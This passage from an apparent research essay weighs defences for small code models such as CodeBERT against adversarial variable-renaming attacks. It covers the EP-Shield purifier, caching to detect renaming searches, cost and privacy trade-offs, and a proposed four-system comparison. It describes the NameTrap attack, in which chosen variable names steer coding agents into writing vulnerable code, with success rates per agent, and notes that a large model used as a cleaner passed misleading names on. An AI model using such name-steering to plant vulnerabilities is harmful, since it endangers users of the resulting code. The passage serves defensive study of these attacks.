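The defender could first replace the names in the code with placeholders and use the result as the cache key. All 2,000 versions in a pure renaming attack would then have the same key, and the defender could detect the attack by counting them, without a language model. The defender could also reuse the first purified version for all later ones, so that the attacker learns nothing from trying more names. This would catch only attackers who search for names on the defended system itself, not those who find one elsewhere and submit it once.

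A spell checker could be another cheap filter, but the judge must still check any program that passes, because an ordinary word can be the wrong name. Such a filter saves money only on the programs it catches, which should be few if attacks are rare.

### Why not let the larger model do the task?

EP-Shield uses a model with 7 billion parameters to protect CodeBERT, which has about 125 million. If the larger model has to process all the code anyway, it could perform CodeBERT's task itself.

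For a single task, replacing CodeBERT with Luna is cheaper than using Luna to purify CodeBERT's inputs. Asking Luna directly whether a function is vulnerable, with 200 tokens of instructions and a 100-token analysis, costs $100 per million functions. EP-Shield's two steps on Luna, plus one run of CodeBERT, cost about $141. Replacement also removes the risk that a bad rewrite turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

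The usual reply, that judging names and finding vulnerabilities are different skills, holds only for clumsy attacks. Recognising a nonsense name takes no knowledge of security, so a model could do it well and still be poor at finding vulnerabilities. But a model that understands code well enough to catch natural but misleading names is probably also good at the victim model's task.

A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate or harder to fool, though. In Han and colleagues' tests on defect detection, StarCoder and CodeLlama were less accurate than CodeBERT and easier for ALERT to fool. Both larger models are old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

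*NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. It chooses variable names that steer an agent towards writing a particular type of vulnerability. Across six agents, the chosen names succeeded 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. Aider was the easiest to steer, at 56.0%, while Codex reached 24.7%. At least some of the tests ran the agents on Qwen-3.5-27B, so a result for Codex doesn't necessarily apply to OpenAI's own models. Names also influenced Qwen-3.5-27B, although it has almost four times as many parameters as EP-Shield.

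Replacing CodeBERT with a larger model may therefore reduce the problem without removing it. A large model used as a cleaner can have the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 kept false names in all 12 of Guzmán Lorenzo's main test runs, so it would have passed them on to the victim model.

### When a separate cleaner makes sense

A specialised victim model may have been trained on information that a general model can't work out from the code. For example, a company might train a small classifier on ten years of its own bug reports to predict which changes will cause failures. A general model wasn't trained on those reports, and retraining a larger one on them may be expensive or require new approval. In that case it makes sense to keep the classifier and clean its inputs.

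One cleaner can also serve several victim models. At the prices above, a cleaner and two small classifiers cost about $149 per million functions, compared with $200 for two separate Luna calls per function. The savings disappear if one Luna call can handle both questions, or if Luna outputs its answers without an analysis. One purified version may not suit every victim, especially an authorship model.

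The third argument is privacy. Mu and colleagues recommend EP-Shield over commercial models for sensitive code because a defender can run it locally. That isn't possible with the flagship models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in November 2026, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists as available only through the companies' services. OpenAI will process code in a chosen region for a 10% surcharge, but the defender still has to send the code off-site.

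Privacy is a reason to use a local model, but a local 7B model could do the victim's task itself, in addition to cleaning its inputs. EP-Shield's training isn't private, because it sends more than 50,000 programs to GPT-4. A company that wanted to retrain the judge on its own code would have to send that code to an outside model or use a local model as the teacher.

### A comparison that would decide it

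Mu and colleagues compare EP-Shield with GPT-4 only as a judge and purifier. They don't test either model on the victim's task. A fair comparison would use the same labelled data for four systems:

- the small victim model alone;
- the small victim model with EP-Shield;
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, fine-tuned to do the victim's task directly;
- the same 7B model, fine-tuned and tested on code with placeholder names.

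The fourth system would show whether removing names protects a larger model without losing too much accuracy. A current commercial model could be a fifth system where privacy allows.

Each system should face an adaptive attacker who is allowed the same number of queries. The results should include clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, cost per million inputs and delay. The test data should include a hard detection task such as Devign. The small models score about 99% on the OWASP Benchmark, so a larger model could hardly improve on them there.

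If the fine-tuned 7B model is at least as accurate as the protected victim, both with and without an attack, a separate cleaner is hard to justify for a single task. That seems likely for vulnerability detection, where a better understanding of code should help the model both do the task and resist the attack. It is less certain when the victim is a small model trained on unusual data. Mu and colleagues already had the 7B model and the labels, so adding it as a third system would have taken one more training run per task.
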